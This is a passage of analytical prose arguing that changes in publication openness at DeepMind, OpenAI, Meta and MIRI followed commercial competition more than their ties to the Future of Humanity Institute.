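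The timing of changes within each organization is more informative, because its ties to FHI changed less than its behaviour did. DeepMind published freely for years while Hassabis was well aware of Bostrom's concerns, and tightened its rules once it had strong competitors. OpenAI kept its language models closed after GPT-2 and released an open one again when Chinese labs were giving theirs away. Meta became more cautious without forming closer ties to FHI. MIRI is the main exception, because it adopted secrecy for reasons that overlapped with FHI's and had little to gain commercially from it. But MIRI had no powerful model to release, so its policy is poor evidence of what a company would give up for the same reasons.
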